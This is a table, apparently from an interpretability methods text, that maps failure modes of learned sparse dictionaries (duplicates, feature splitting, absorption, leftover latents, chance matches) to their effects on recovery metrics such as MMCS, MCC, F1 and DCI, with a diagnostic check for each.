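| What the dictionary contains | MMCS and MCC | Reverse average | Best F1 | DCI | Question to ask, and how to answer it |
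|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates that take turns firing | No change | Stays high | Falls | Completeness falls | How many latents share the feature? Count those above the recovery threshold. |
| A feature split into varieties | Fall | Falls | Falls | Completeness falls | Do the parts cover the feature? Choose a group on some of the data, then report its F1 on the rest and its size. |
| Absorption | Fall for the specific feature | Falls slightly | Falls for the general feature | Both parts fall | When does the general latent fail? Compare its recall with and without the specific feature. |
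| Leftover latents | Little change | Falls | Little change | Little change | What share of latents match something planted? Report precision over latents. |
| Chance matches | Rise, especially in few dimensions | Rises | Rises for common features | Can rise with few samples | Would an unrelated dictionary do as well? Repeat the full procedure with random directions or shuffled activity. |
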